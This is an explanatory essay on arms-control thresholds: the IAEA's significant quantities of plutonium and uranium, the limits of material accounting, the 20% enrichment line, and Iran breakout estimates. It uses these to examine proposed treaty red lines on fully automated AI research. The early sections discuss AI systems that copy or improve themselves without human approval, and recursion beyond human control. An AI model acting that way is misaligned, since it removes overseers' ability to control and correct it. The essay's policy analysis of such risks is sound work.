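# Arms-control precedents for measurable thresholds, and what they imply for a treaty line on automated AI research

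## What a threshold does, and why automated AI research would need one

An arms-control threshold is a measurable limit that states use in place of an idea too vague to enforce. Governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had to decide how much plutonium might be enough for a bomb. Exporters who agreed not to sell "nuclear-capable" missiles needed a way to distinguish them from rockets for weather research. For more than fifty years, negotiators and officials have answered such questions with a quantity or a list, attached a duty or a ban to it, and continued to argue about it, sometimes for decades.

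Since 2024 scientists and strategists have proposed a new line of this kind for artificial intelligence (AI). It would fall at or near *fully automated AI research*, in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human contribution. No agreed definition exists. Researchers already use AI systems for part of their work, so the line would have to mark a point in a gradual change. The older cases show how states turned loose ideas into limits that inspectors, customs officers and rival governments could check.

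### From a concept to a number

Speed limits show the steps on a small scale. A town wants to prevent dangerous driving, which is the *concept*, the thing it actually wants to limit, stated in words. A police officer cannot measure danger directly, because it depends on the weather, the brakes, the driver's attention and nearby pedestrians. But speed tracks danger fairly closely, and a radar gun can measure it in a second. So the town uses speed as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the concept. It then picks a value, say 50 km/h, as the *threshold*, the point on the proxy at which a duty, a ban or a response begins.

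A speed limit needs more than a number on a sign. The police have to settle how often to calibrate the radar gun, how many km/h to allow for its error, and whether an average between two cameras counts as well as a single reading. Drivers need a court where they can dispute a reading. The town needs a way to change the number when the cars or the roads change, such as a council vote after a traffic survey. People who set limits tend to think late about how to change them, and this has caused trouble in arms control.

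The limit will be wrong in some cases, however carefully the town chooses it. A driver doing 60 km/h on a dry, empty road at four in the morning endangers hardly anyone but still gets a fine. A threshold that covers harmless cases like this one is *over-inclusive*. Driving past a school in thick fog at 45 km/h is dangerous but within the limit. A threshold that misses dangerous cases like this one is *under-inclusive*, and most thresholds have both faults.

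An over-inclusive error is a safe journey that breaks the speed limit, and an under-inclusive error is a dangerous journey that doesn't. If the town lowers the limit, over-inclusive errors can only increase or stay the same, and under-inclusive errors can only decrease or stay the same. Raising the limit does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the town needs a proxy that tracks danger more closely, or an extra one, such as a lower limit near schools or in rain.

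In arms control, an over-inclusive limit usually harms firms that cannot export civilian machines or states that cannot buy them, while an under-inclusive limit endangers people within reach of the weapon. This difference in who is harmed helps explain many of the disputes over numbers.

Thresholds also become outdated. Better brakes make 50 km/h less dangerous than it was in older cars, but the speed limit stays the same. Drivers learn where the cameras are and slow down only there. Weapons and computers change faster than roads do, and the people who build them have more reason than a commuter to design around a limit.

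Many traffic codes deal with part of this by keeping a general offence of dangerous driving alongside the speed limit, so the driver in the fog can still face a charge. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure. Under its *general purpose criterion*, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Applying this broad rule takes judgement. The convention also has three *schedules*, lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, and applying these is mostly bookkeeping.

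### Four kinds of instrument

Limits that look much alike on paper can bind states very differently. The strongest form is a binding treaty. States that ratify one owe each other compliance under international law, and they usually accept set procedures for leaving or amending it. Examples are the Chemical Weapons Convention and two treaties that are now defunct, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which constrained missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which constrained ground-launched missiles.

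The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) is also binding, but it does not contain the best-known number in nuclear inspection. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives no weight of plutonium or uranium. Article II commits states without nuclear weapons not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires those states to accept safeguards (inspections and accounting) on all their peaceful nuclear material, on terms that each negotiates with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate. The treaty's most precise threshold is the date in its definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which is one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

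The number belongs to a second kind of instrument, an inspection agency's working value. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The agency uses it to set its detection goals, and so to decide what inspections a facility needs and how often (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The definition appears in the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*, which the IAEA says "has no legal status". Inspectors use the number to plan their visits, and it does not mark where a breach of the treaty begins.

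A value is easier to correct if it is kept out of the treaty text. A figure in kilograms in the NPT would have been about as hard to correct as the treaty itself. A majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors, must approve any amendment. The amendment takes effect only after a majority made up in the same way has ratified it, and only for the states that ratify.

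The third kind is the voluntary *supplier arrangement*, in which a group of exporting states applies common export rules without a treaty obligation. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose strictest class, *Category I*, covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The limits on computer exports also come from a voluntary arrangement, in recent decades the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. Members write the common rules into their own export laws, and each government decides on its own licences. States outside the group have made no commitments. A country that builds a Category I missile at home with its own parts breaks no rule of the missile regime.

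The last kind is one state's own export rule. American regulations rated computers with a formula called *Composite Theoretical Performance* (CTP) and, from 2006, with its successor, *Adjusted Peak Performance* (APP). Exporting a computer above a given score to certain destinations required a licence. The formulas followed the supplier states' common list, so computers are an example of both kinds. Washington also set its own limits by country of destination, which it could revise without negotiating with other states.

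*Breakout time*, the estimated time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, fits none of the four. Governments and analysts calculate it, and American officials used it as a yardstick when negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was a political commitment and not a treaty.

| Case | Concept | Proxy or list | Kind of instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Enough for a bomb | Kilograms of nuclear material | Inspection agency's working value |
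| Breakout time | Closeness to a bomb | Weeks or months to make the material | Estimate; yardstick in a political deal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapon | Purpose, plus three schedules | Binding treaty |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Nuclear-capable missile | Range and payload | Voluntary supplier arrangement |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missile | Range | Binding treaty |
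| ABM Treaty | Defence against long-range missiles | Characteristics of tests | Binding treaty |
| Nuclear-test treaties | Nuclear weapon test | Explosive yield | Binding treaties; the 1996 ban is not in force |
| Computer export limits | Dangerous computer | CTP, later APP | Voluntary supplier arrangement and national export rules |

### Two red lines for automated AI research

A state can also draw a line without any legal instrument, by announcing how it will respond if another state commits a certain act. In deterrence, such an act is called a *red line*. The best-known proposal for automated AI research, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), takes this form. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

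The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state built such a system and kept control of it, it might find weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent. If it lost control, every other state would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the paper argues that states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally physical strikes and broader hostilities. The paper says it describes a deterrent dynamic and does not advocate attacks on anyone's AI facilities, but it recommends that states maintain the dynamic deliberately,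 with clear escalation ladders and inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "destabilizing" AI projects from data centres that merely run consumer services, which they want states to spare, so a rival must be able to tell the two apart before it acts. They single out what they call an *intelligence recursion*, "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. In their example, one AI system does world-class research at perhaps 100 times human pace, and a developer makes 10,000 copies of it, which design the next generation among themselves. Even a tenfold overall speed-up, they add, would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They also name fully autonomous AI research, expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as three critical capabilities on which policy should be based. They prefer these to any test for "AGI"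 (artificial general intelligence), a term they find too vague.

Hendrycks gave a more concrete example of a red line in a post on X, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes in its critique *Refining MAIM* (2025). His example was a "fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He added that such a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and sabotage it. MIRI disputes whether they could. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) restated the line as a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state "fully autonomously engineering the next generation of AI".

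The other formula is a year older and comes from scientists. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on extreme risks from AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, on self-copying and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. Under the first, an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the rule covers a system that builds its own successor as well as one that rewrites itself.

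The participants included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. On the second day they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. That enthusiasm did not commit the Chinese government to anything. A later statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, proposes that developers be required to demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines.

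"Red line" has a looser sense in the scientists' text than in Hendrycks's. The scientists meant a limit that governments would enforce through domestic law, with registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model), and with access to world markets as the incentive. They gave no values for those thresholds. Hendrycks's line is a warning from one state to another, backed by the threat of sabotage. His fleet crosses the line when it does the research, whereas the scientists' rule concerns what a system is *able* to do, and so could apply to a model that has never done it.

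### The words that both formulas leave open

Neither formula yet has a proxy, a number or a procedure for judging doubtful cases. Three words in particular would need agreed definitions before an inspector or an intelligence analyst could apply either formula.

It is unclear whether research is "fully" automated if AI systems do all the experiments but a human director chooses the research goals once a month. If ten people remain in a laboratory that once employed a thousand, humans do a tiny share of the work, but those ten may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Hendrycks's example also specifies "thousands" of AIs, but leaves unclear what counts as one AI when a single model can run as thousands of copies at once, and whether a few hundred faster AIs would also count.

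AI research includes writing code, running experiments, building infrastructure, preparing data, choosing what to try next and, less directly, designing chips. An AI system might do nearly all of one of these tasks and very little of another. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counts machine-learning experiments, infrastructure and security engineering as software research and development. It also describes models that improve by repeatedly generating their own training data and learning from it, under a learning method that stays fixed. Whether this is research or just training depends on the definition, and a developer facing a ban on automated research would prefer to call it training.

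The scientists' rule requires "explicit human approval and assistance" but does not specify who approves, how often, or how much that person must understand. One signature could cover a single experiment, a training run or a year's programme. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the organisation that supports the dialogues, write that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that in military command, "human in the loop" could become a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". "Assistance" is also hard to define, since a technician who replaces a failed chip has, in some sense, assisted.

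The rule also does not settle whether a model has crossed the line if it is "able" to improve itself in a laboratory test but has no access to the computers it would need. Judging whether two systems have "similar" abilities requires a scale on which to compare them.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can work before its terms are given numbers. They point out that the law relies on deliberately open terms such as "reasonable" and still constrains behaviour, and they expect talks between states to clarify a red line over time. But they reject thresholds as empty as "AGI". Clymer and colleagues partly defined a milestone short of full automation, the point at which AI agents automate "most" of a laboratory's internal research and engineering. They say a laboratory has reached it when giving up the agents would reduce the laboratory's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers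 and researchers. They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they addressed them to companies, which can look up their own productivity, whereas a rival state would have to estimate it from outside.

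## The significant quantity: how much plutonium or uranium counts as a bomb

The states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty never agreed on how much plutonium is enough for a bomb. Their inspection agreements with the IAEA follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153, which defines the objective of inspections as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". *Diversion* means taking material out of peaceful use, for weapons or for unknown purposes. The model text does not specify a weight for "significant" or a number of days for "timely".

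The IAEA asked its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, to work out the numbers. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group worked on the problem for several years and decided that it needed values for the quantity of nuclear material, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it sent its estimates to the agency's director of safeguards as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

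The quantities for weapon-usable material go back further. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine point out that the IAEA gave a 1967 United Nations document as the source. Cochran and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and wrote their report to get the numbers changed. The IAEA still uses the same numbers.

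### The values

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets the significant quantity (SQ) at 8 kg for plutonium and 8 kg for uranium-233, an isotope that reactors can make from thorium. For highly enriched uranium, the SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and uranium counts as highly enriched once enrichment raises that share to 20%. The 25 kg includes only the uranium-235, so one SQ of uranium enriched to exactly 20% weighs 125 kg.

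The agency calls all of these *direct-use* materials, because a state could make a bomb from them without enriching them further. Uranium below 20% is *indirect-use* material, with an SQ of 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency also expresses this as 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment. Thorium has an SQ of 20 tonnes.

An SQ is larger than the amount of material in a finished bomb because the agency adds an allowance for unavoidable losses in processing and machining. The agency warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

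The Glossary has no legal status and does not permit states to divert small amounts of material. A state that diverts 2 kg of plutonium to a weapon breaks its agreement, as does one that diverts 20 kg.

### From kilograms to inspections

To decide how often inspectors should look, the agency also estimates a *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn each form of material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state already has the workshops, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part. It excludes transport and final assembly. The agency derived *timeliness goals* from these estimates, the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection. The table lists the SQs and conversion times alongside the timeliness goals from the 2001 edition of the IAEA Glossary.

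| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as unirradiated compounds or mixtures | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |
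| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

Inspectors therefore need to check a store of separated plutonium about once a month and a pond of spent fuel about four times a year. Cochran thought 7 to 10 days was a fair estimate of the time needed to turn metal into bomb parts, because American records suggest that Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. By that estimate, a goal of one month is three or four times too long to catch a state before it has its parts. He added that even a month leaves no time for the agency to report to its board, for the board to report to the UN Security Council, and for diplomats to act. In practice, he wrote, inspections were less frequent than the goals required because budgets were tight and member states were reluctant.

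Inspections at each plant have to meet a quantity goal and a timeliness goal. To meet the quantity goal, inspectors must be able to conclude that no SQ has gone missing over a *material balance period*, usually a year. To meet the timeliness goal, they must be able to conclude that nobody has removed a whole SQ at once. Heinonen (2017), a former head of IAEA safeguards, writes that the agency gave more weight to quantity when it judged its own results.

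Much of the work of tracking quantity is bookkeeping. The plant's operator starts with the stock at the beginning of the year, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should hold 250 kg. If the count finds 247 kg, the *material unaccounted for* is 3 kg. This figure should be zero in a plant that handles only whole fuel assemblies, but it almost never is in a plant that handles liquids and powders, because every measurement has some error.

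Inspectors choose how many samples to take based on the chance of detection they want. The agency's 2001 values were 90% for a "high" chance and 20% for a "low" one. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to avoid spending inspectors' time on plants where nothing was wrong.

### When the measurement error is larger than the threshold

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to treat 800 tonnes of fuel a year. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Lyman (2005) used Rokkasho to show what the 8 kg significant quantity means in practice, drawing on a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of MIT. Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

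Spent fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, so the plant would separate 7 to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. One SQ is about 0.1% of that. The expected error in a reprocessing plant's annual balance was about 1%, or about ten SQs for this plant.

Miller calculated the smallest loss that bookkeeping could reliably detect as E = 3.29 × δ × A, where A is the plutonium that passes through between two physical counts and δ is the relative error. Miller's result implies an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg, so an error of 1% is 75 kg, or about nine SQs. To limit false alarms to 5% of years, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below 1.645 times the error, or about 123 kg. They can also catch a real diversion 95% of the time only if it is at least another 123 kg above that threshold. The two margins add up to 3.29 times the error, or about 246 kg, which is more than 30 SQs.

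If someone took exactly one SQ over the year, then on the same assumptions the books would raise an alarm with a probability of about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything. Inspectors can therefore learn almost nothing from an alarm or its absence about whether a diversion of the size the agency wants to detect has happened.

Better measurements would help, but the error would have to fall to about 0.03% before accounting could detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence. The agency's expected error for a plutonium reprocessing plant was 1% when Miller wrote, and it had not changed in the 2022 Glossary. The other remedy is to count more often. The formula gives a detectable loss of about 20 kg with monthly counts and less than 5 kg with weekly counts, and Miller concluded that weekly counts would be enough to detect the sudden removal of one SQ. However, a full count takes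 about a week, because the operator has to stop and clean out the equipment. Modern plants therefore estimate what is inside the running equipment, a method called near-real-time accountancy, and the accuracy of their accounting depends on those estimates.

Nuclear facilities have lost track of many SQs of plutonium at a time. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai-mura, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment until the unaccounted amount reached about 69 kg in 1994. Measurements of the residue had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken an SQ. The operator spent $100 million clearing out and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 had brought the figure below 10 kg. In 2003 Japan disclosed a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg at the reprocessing plant on the same site, then explained all but 59 kg of it as waste and radioactive decay. At the British plant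 Thorp, a feed pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the operator's accountants saw the first sign only after eight months. Lyman argues that a thief or a government could have hidden a diversion among errors of this size, though he does not claim that anyone stole material in these cases.

Inspectors supplement bookkeeping with cameras and seals, which INFCIRC/153 calls important complementary measures. These can show that a door stayed shut even when the books are too imprecise to show that no material was removed. Lyman and Cochran trust these measures less than the IAEA does, because the suspect may be the plant's own operator.

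The IAEA recognised that it could not meet the goal at large plants. For a time it used a looser target based on what its instruments could detect, but by 1991 it had dropped that target from its criteria. Some observers saw this as a tightening of standards, while Lyman thought it could equally have been meant to hide how poor the detection capability was.

### Eight kilograms, four or one

In August 1994, after German authorities seized plutonium and uranium apparently smuggled out of Russia, Cochran and Paine asked the IAEA to cut its values for direct-use material about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

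The Nagasaki bomb used about 6.1 kg of plutonium and had the force of 20,000 tonnes of explosive. Cochran and Paine estimated that the same design with half the plutonium would still have had the force of about 1,000 tonnes, enough to wreck some 40 city blocks. By 1951, American designers were testing devices with much less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb. David Kyd, a spokesman for the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates of how much material a bomb needs were too high.

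The value therefore doesn't match the wording of the definition. "Cannot be excluded" is a cautious test, so if nobody can exclude a bomb made from 4 kg, the test implies an SQ of 4 kg or less. Moore warns against the common practice of calling the SQ the minimum amount needed for a weapon.

The agency had two reasons for a higher figure. A state loses some metal in manufacture, so it must divert more than it puts in the bomb, and the agency was thinking of a country's first, crude device. It wrote that only the nuclear-weapon states had the "highly sophisticated techniques" for using less, and that these were special cases it could leave aside. Carson Mark, who led weapons design at Los Alamos from 1950 to 1970, agreed that expert designers could use less material but doubted that terrorist groups could. He called the announcement of a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

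Cochran and Paine answered that a state can recover much of the metal it loses, and that it might take a little from each of several plants, so a careful inspectorate would set its figure below one bomb's worth. On the crude device, they replied that the same inspections covered Germany and Japan, whose engineers were as good as any, and that much of the necessary knowledge had become public over fifty years. These replies are strong for an industrial state. Mark's doubt carries more weight for a small group with stolen material, but the IAEA's inspections exist to detect diversion by states.

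Bruno Pellaud, the head of the agency's safeguards department, defended the values on other grounds in his written reply. He said the agency had reviewed them repeatedly and had considered the mass needed, the type of material, the spread of weapons knowledge and the cost of inspections. He also argued that the chance of detection rises gradually with the amount taken and does not jump at 8 kg. The Rokkasho figures support this argument, but they also show that the gradual rise gives little protection against losses near 8 kg. The chance of an alarm would be about 6% for a loss of 8 kg, 50% for 123 kg and 95% for 246 kg.

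Cost was the hardest objection to answer. Kyd said that lower thresholds could easily double the $68 million a year that the agency spent on inspecting nuclear facilities, with about 200 inspectors for some 1,000 sites. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said that operators would have to refit their plants with new instruments, and suspected that the real aim was to shut down reprocessing. Three decades later, Moore estimated that halving the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require the agency to inspect about twice as often. Since the agency is chronically short of money, any change becomes a political fight among its members.

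To show the effect of a lower SQ, Cochran and Paine described a hypothetical plant where 15 kg of plutonium settles in the equipment each year and the operator can measure the residue to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. With an SQ of 8 kg, inspectors would have no reason to demand a shutdown and a full clean-out for about five years, whereas with an SQ of 1 kg they would demand one in the first year. A lower SQ would force the agency and the operator to deal with the uncertainty sooner, though it would not make any instrument more accurate.

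Other authorities use lower numbers. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, a difference Moore attributes to its assumptions about the adversary. US rules against theft require the highest level of protection for 2 kg or more of plutonium in pure form. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear arms, wanted the IAEA to lower its figure to 4 kg or perhaps somewhat less. Moore cites a 2016 article in the *Nonproliferation Review* by Braden Goddard, Alexander Solodov and Vitaly Fedchenko, which called for a review of the IAEA's figures.

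None of this has changed the values. They are legally easy to correct because they are outside the treaty text, but this has made little difference, because the governments that would have to approve a lower number would also have to pay for the extra inspections.

### The 20% line

The boundary between direct-use and indirect-use uranium, at 20% enrichment, causes a sharper problem. A stock of 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20% contains 25 kg of uranium-235 and counts as one SQ, and the 2001 goals call for checking it every month. Adding less than 1 kg of natural uranium lowers the enrichment to about 19.9%. The mixture still contains 25 kg of uranium-235, but it now counts as a third of an SQ, and the goals call for checking it once a year.

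The higher figure of 75 kg makes sense for natural uranium, because an enrichment plant leaves a third or more of the uranium-235 behind in its waste. When the starting uranium is enriched to just below 20%, very little is left behind. Cochran calculated that 375 kg of uranium at 20%, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, would yield about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium. That is three direct-use SQs, so one indirect-use SQ at this enrichment is enough for three bombs by the agency's reckoning.

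The 20% line mattered less when almost all power reactors ran on fuel enriched to below 5%. Many designs for small modular reactors need *high-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU), uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. In June 2024 Lyman, Garwin, Scott Kemp, Mark Deinert and Frank von Hippel argued in *Science* that HALEU can be used in a weapon without further enrichment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) presents this as a break with "a widely held assumption". If the claim is right, the 20% line puts weapon-usable material on the low-enriched side, and changing the 25 kg or 75 kg quantity would not fix that.

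The American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, rejected the article that September. It wrote that research reactors had used such fuel for more than 60 years "with no evidence of attempted diversion or misuse", and that the article ignored existing safeguards and export controls. That record is reassuring about the past, but it does not answer the physical claim. It also comes from research reactors, while the *Science* article's concern was the use of this material as a standard fuel for power stations around the world.

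Both sides wanted the US government to assess the risk, as the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) noted in its response. In January 2025 the agency, part of the Department of Energy, announced that it was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies. According to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, NNSA's head, Jill Hruby, named enrichment as only one of four factors that count: "reactor type, fuel enrichment level, fuel quantity, and fuel form".

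Lyman returned to the matter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025 with a newly declassified document, nearly 50 years old, containing US Nuclear Regulatory Commission comments on a State Department cable about uranium with a high fissile content and IAEA safeguards. According to the journal's summary, reproduced in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, November 10, 2025* (2025), the document reveals an urgent need for an international review of reactors that run on HALEU. Lyman called the origins of the safeguards system "murky". He also noted that the IAEA published the 20% boundary and both uranium values in its first safeguards glossary, in 1980, and still uses them to set its inspection goals.

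Meanwhile the amounts are growing. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) reports that the agency is diluting surplus American highly enriched uranium to make HALEU for industry. In May 2026 the agency announced that it had moved 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from Japan to the United States (Salem, 2026, *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*). A shipment of that size could contain up to 340 kg of uranium-235, which is about four and a half SQs by the IAEA's indirect-use figure and would be nearly fourteen by the direct-use figure.

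### A different plan for each state

The IAEA has responded to some of these weaknesses without changing the numbers. Between 1988 and 1995 it drew up its Safeguards Criteria, which set the inspections for each type of plant according to the type and amount of material there. The agency assumed that any state might have hidden workshops that could turn diverted material into a bomb. A plant in a small country with no other nuclear industry therefore received the same inspections as an identical plant in a country with reprocessing and enrichment.

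In the early 2000s the agency began writing a separate plan for each state, under what it now calls the *State-level concept*. It started with states where it had already concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To reach that conclusion, it needs an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and it must find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency extended the approach to other states from 2011, and has used the same method for every plan since 2014.

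Analysts first work out the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain one SQ of material in metal form. One route might be to divert spent fuel, separate the plutonium secretly at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden site. For the steps along each route the agency sets objectives and a target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a certain time. It then chooses the inspections that will meet the targets. Six factors shape the plan:

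- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- the competence of its national accounting system
- the agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as inspections at short notice
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience in the country

The agency describes these factors as objective and says that the analysis of routes involves no judgement about a state's intentions.

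Under this system, the agency still measures diversions in SQs, and SQ values are the same for every state, but the time and effort attached to them now vary. Even under the 2001 rules, the agency could accept longer timeliness goals where it had found no undeclared activity. The safeguards concepts chapter of the 2022 Glossary no longer has an entry for the one-month, three-month and one-year goals, although the old criteria are still the main basis for inspections in states without a plan of their own.

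A plan for each state can send inspectors where a diversion is more likely to succeed, which a uniform number could not do, but it also makes the agency harder to check. Lyman could test the old goals against the Rokkasho plant because the IAEA had published its 8 kg threshold for plutonium and its one-month goal for detecting a diversion. The state plans and their targets are internal IAEA documents. Lyman warned in 2005 that the agency was moving towards the new approach at the expense of better measurement in the declared plants that hold the plutonium.

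## Breakout time: how fast a state could make material for a bomb

The IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) is also used in negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme and in arguments for bombing it. Governments want to know the *breakout time* of a state that openly runs enrichment plants, meaning how long it would need, if it decided today, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The usual calculation sets the target at one SQ, 25 kg of uranium-235.

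The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms-control agreements, points out in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that every country has a breakout time. The paper gives the IAEA's plutonium figure as 4 kg instead of the correct 8 kg, but the error does not affect the estimates for Iran, which concern uranium.

### The arithmetic

Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to concentrate the uranium-235. Engineers measure enrichment work in *separative work units* (SWU). Estimating breakout time requires knowing how much uranium is in stock, its enrichment level, the number of centrifuges, the output of each, and how much weapons-grade uranium the state wants to make. Dividing the remaining work by the work the centrifuges can do in a year gives the breakout time in years.

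Olli Heinonen, the former head of IAEA safeguards, published breakout estimates shortly before the 2015 deal in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He assumed a bomb would need about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, containing roughly 25 kg of uranium-235. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was running about 9,000 of its first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, and the latest version of the IR-1 produced about 1 SWU a year. At that rate, the enrichment would take a little over half a year, and Heinonen's estimate was six to seven months.

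Iran also had several tonnes of gas already enriched to 3.5%, and starting from that gas cut his estimate to three months. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.5% there are about 28, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there is less than one. Most of the unwanted atoms are removed in the early stages, so most of the work is done then. The Arms Control Association estimates that reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort of reaching weapons grade. A state with a stock of enriched uranium has therefore already done part of the work of making material for a bomb.

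### How the 2015 deal bought a year

Before an interim agreement in November 2013, estimates put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Under the agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted that stock.

The final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them for ten years. For 15 years it could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride and enrich to no more than 3.67%.

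These two limits work together. An essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank that opposed the emerging deal, put the low-enriched uranium needed for one SQ at roughly 1,000 kg. A state with only 300 kg would run out and have to enrich natural uranium with fewer machines. American negotiators chose the one-year breakout time first, then looked for limits that would produce it.

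The published estimates from the period show how the time grows as the machines and the stock shrink.

| IR-1s running | Starting material | Estimated breakout time | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 18,000 | 3.5% gas, several tonnes | 4–6 weeks | Washington Institute |
| About 9,000 | 3.5% gas, several tonnes | 3 months | Washington Institute |
| About 9,000 | Natural uranium | 6–7 months | Washington Institute |
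| 6,500 | 500 kg of 3.5% gas, then natural uranium | 7–8 months | Washington Institute |
| 6,000 | 500 kg of low-enriched uranium | 1 year | Institute for Science and International Security, quoted by FPRI |
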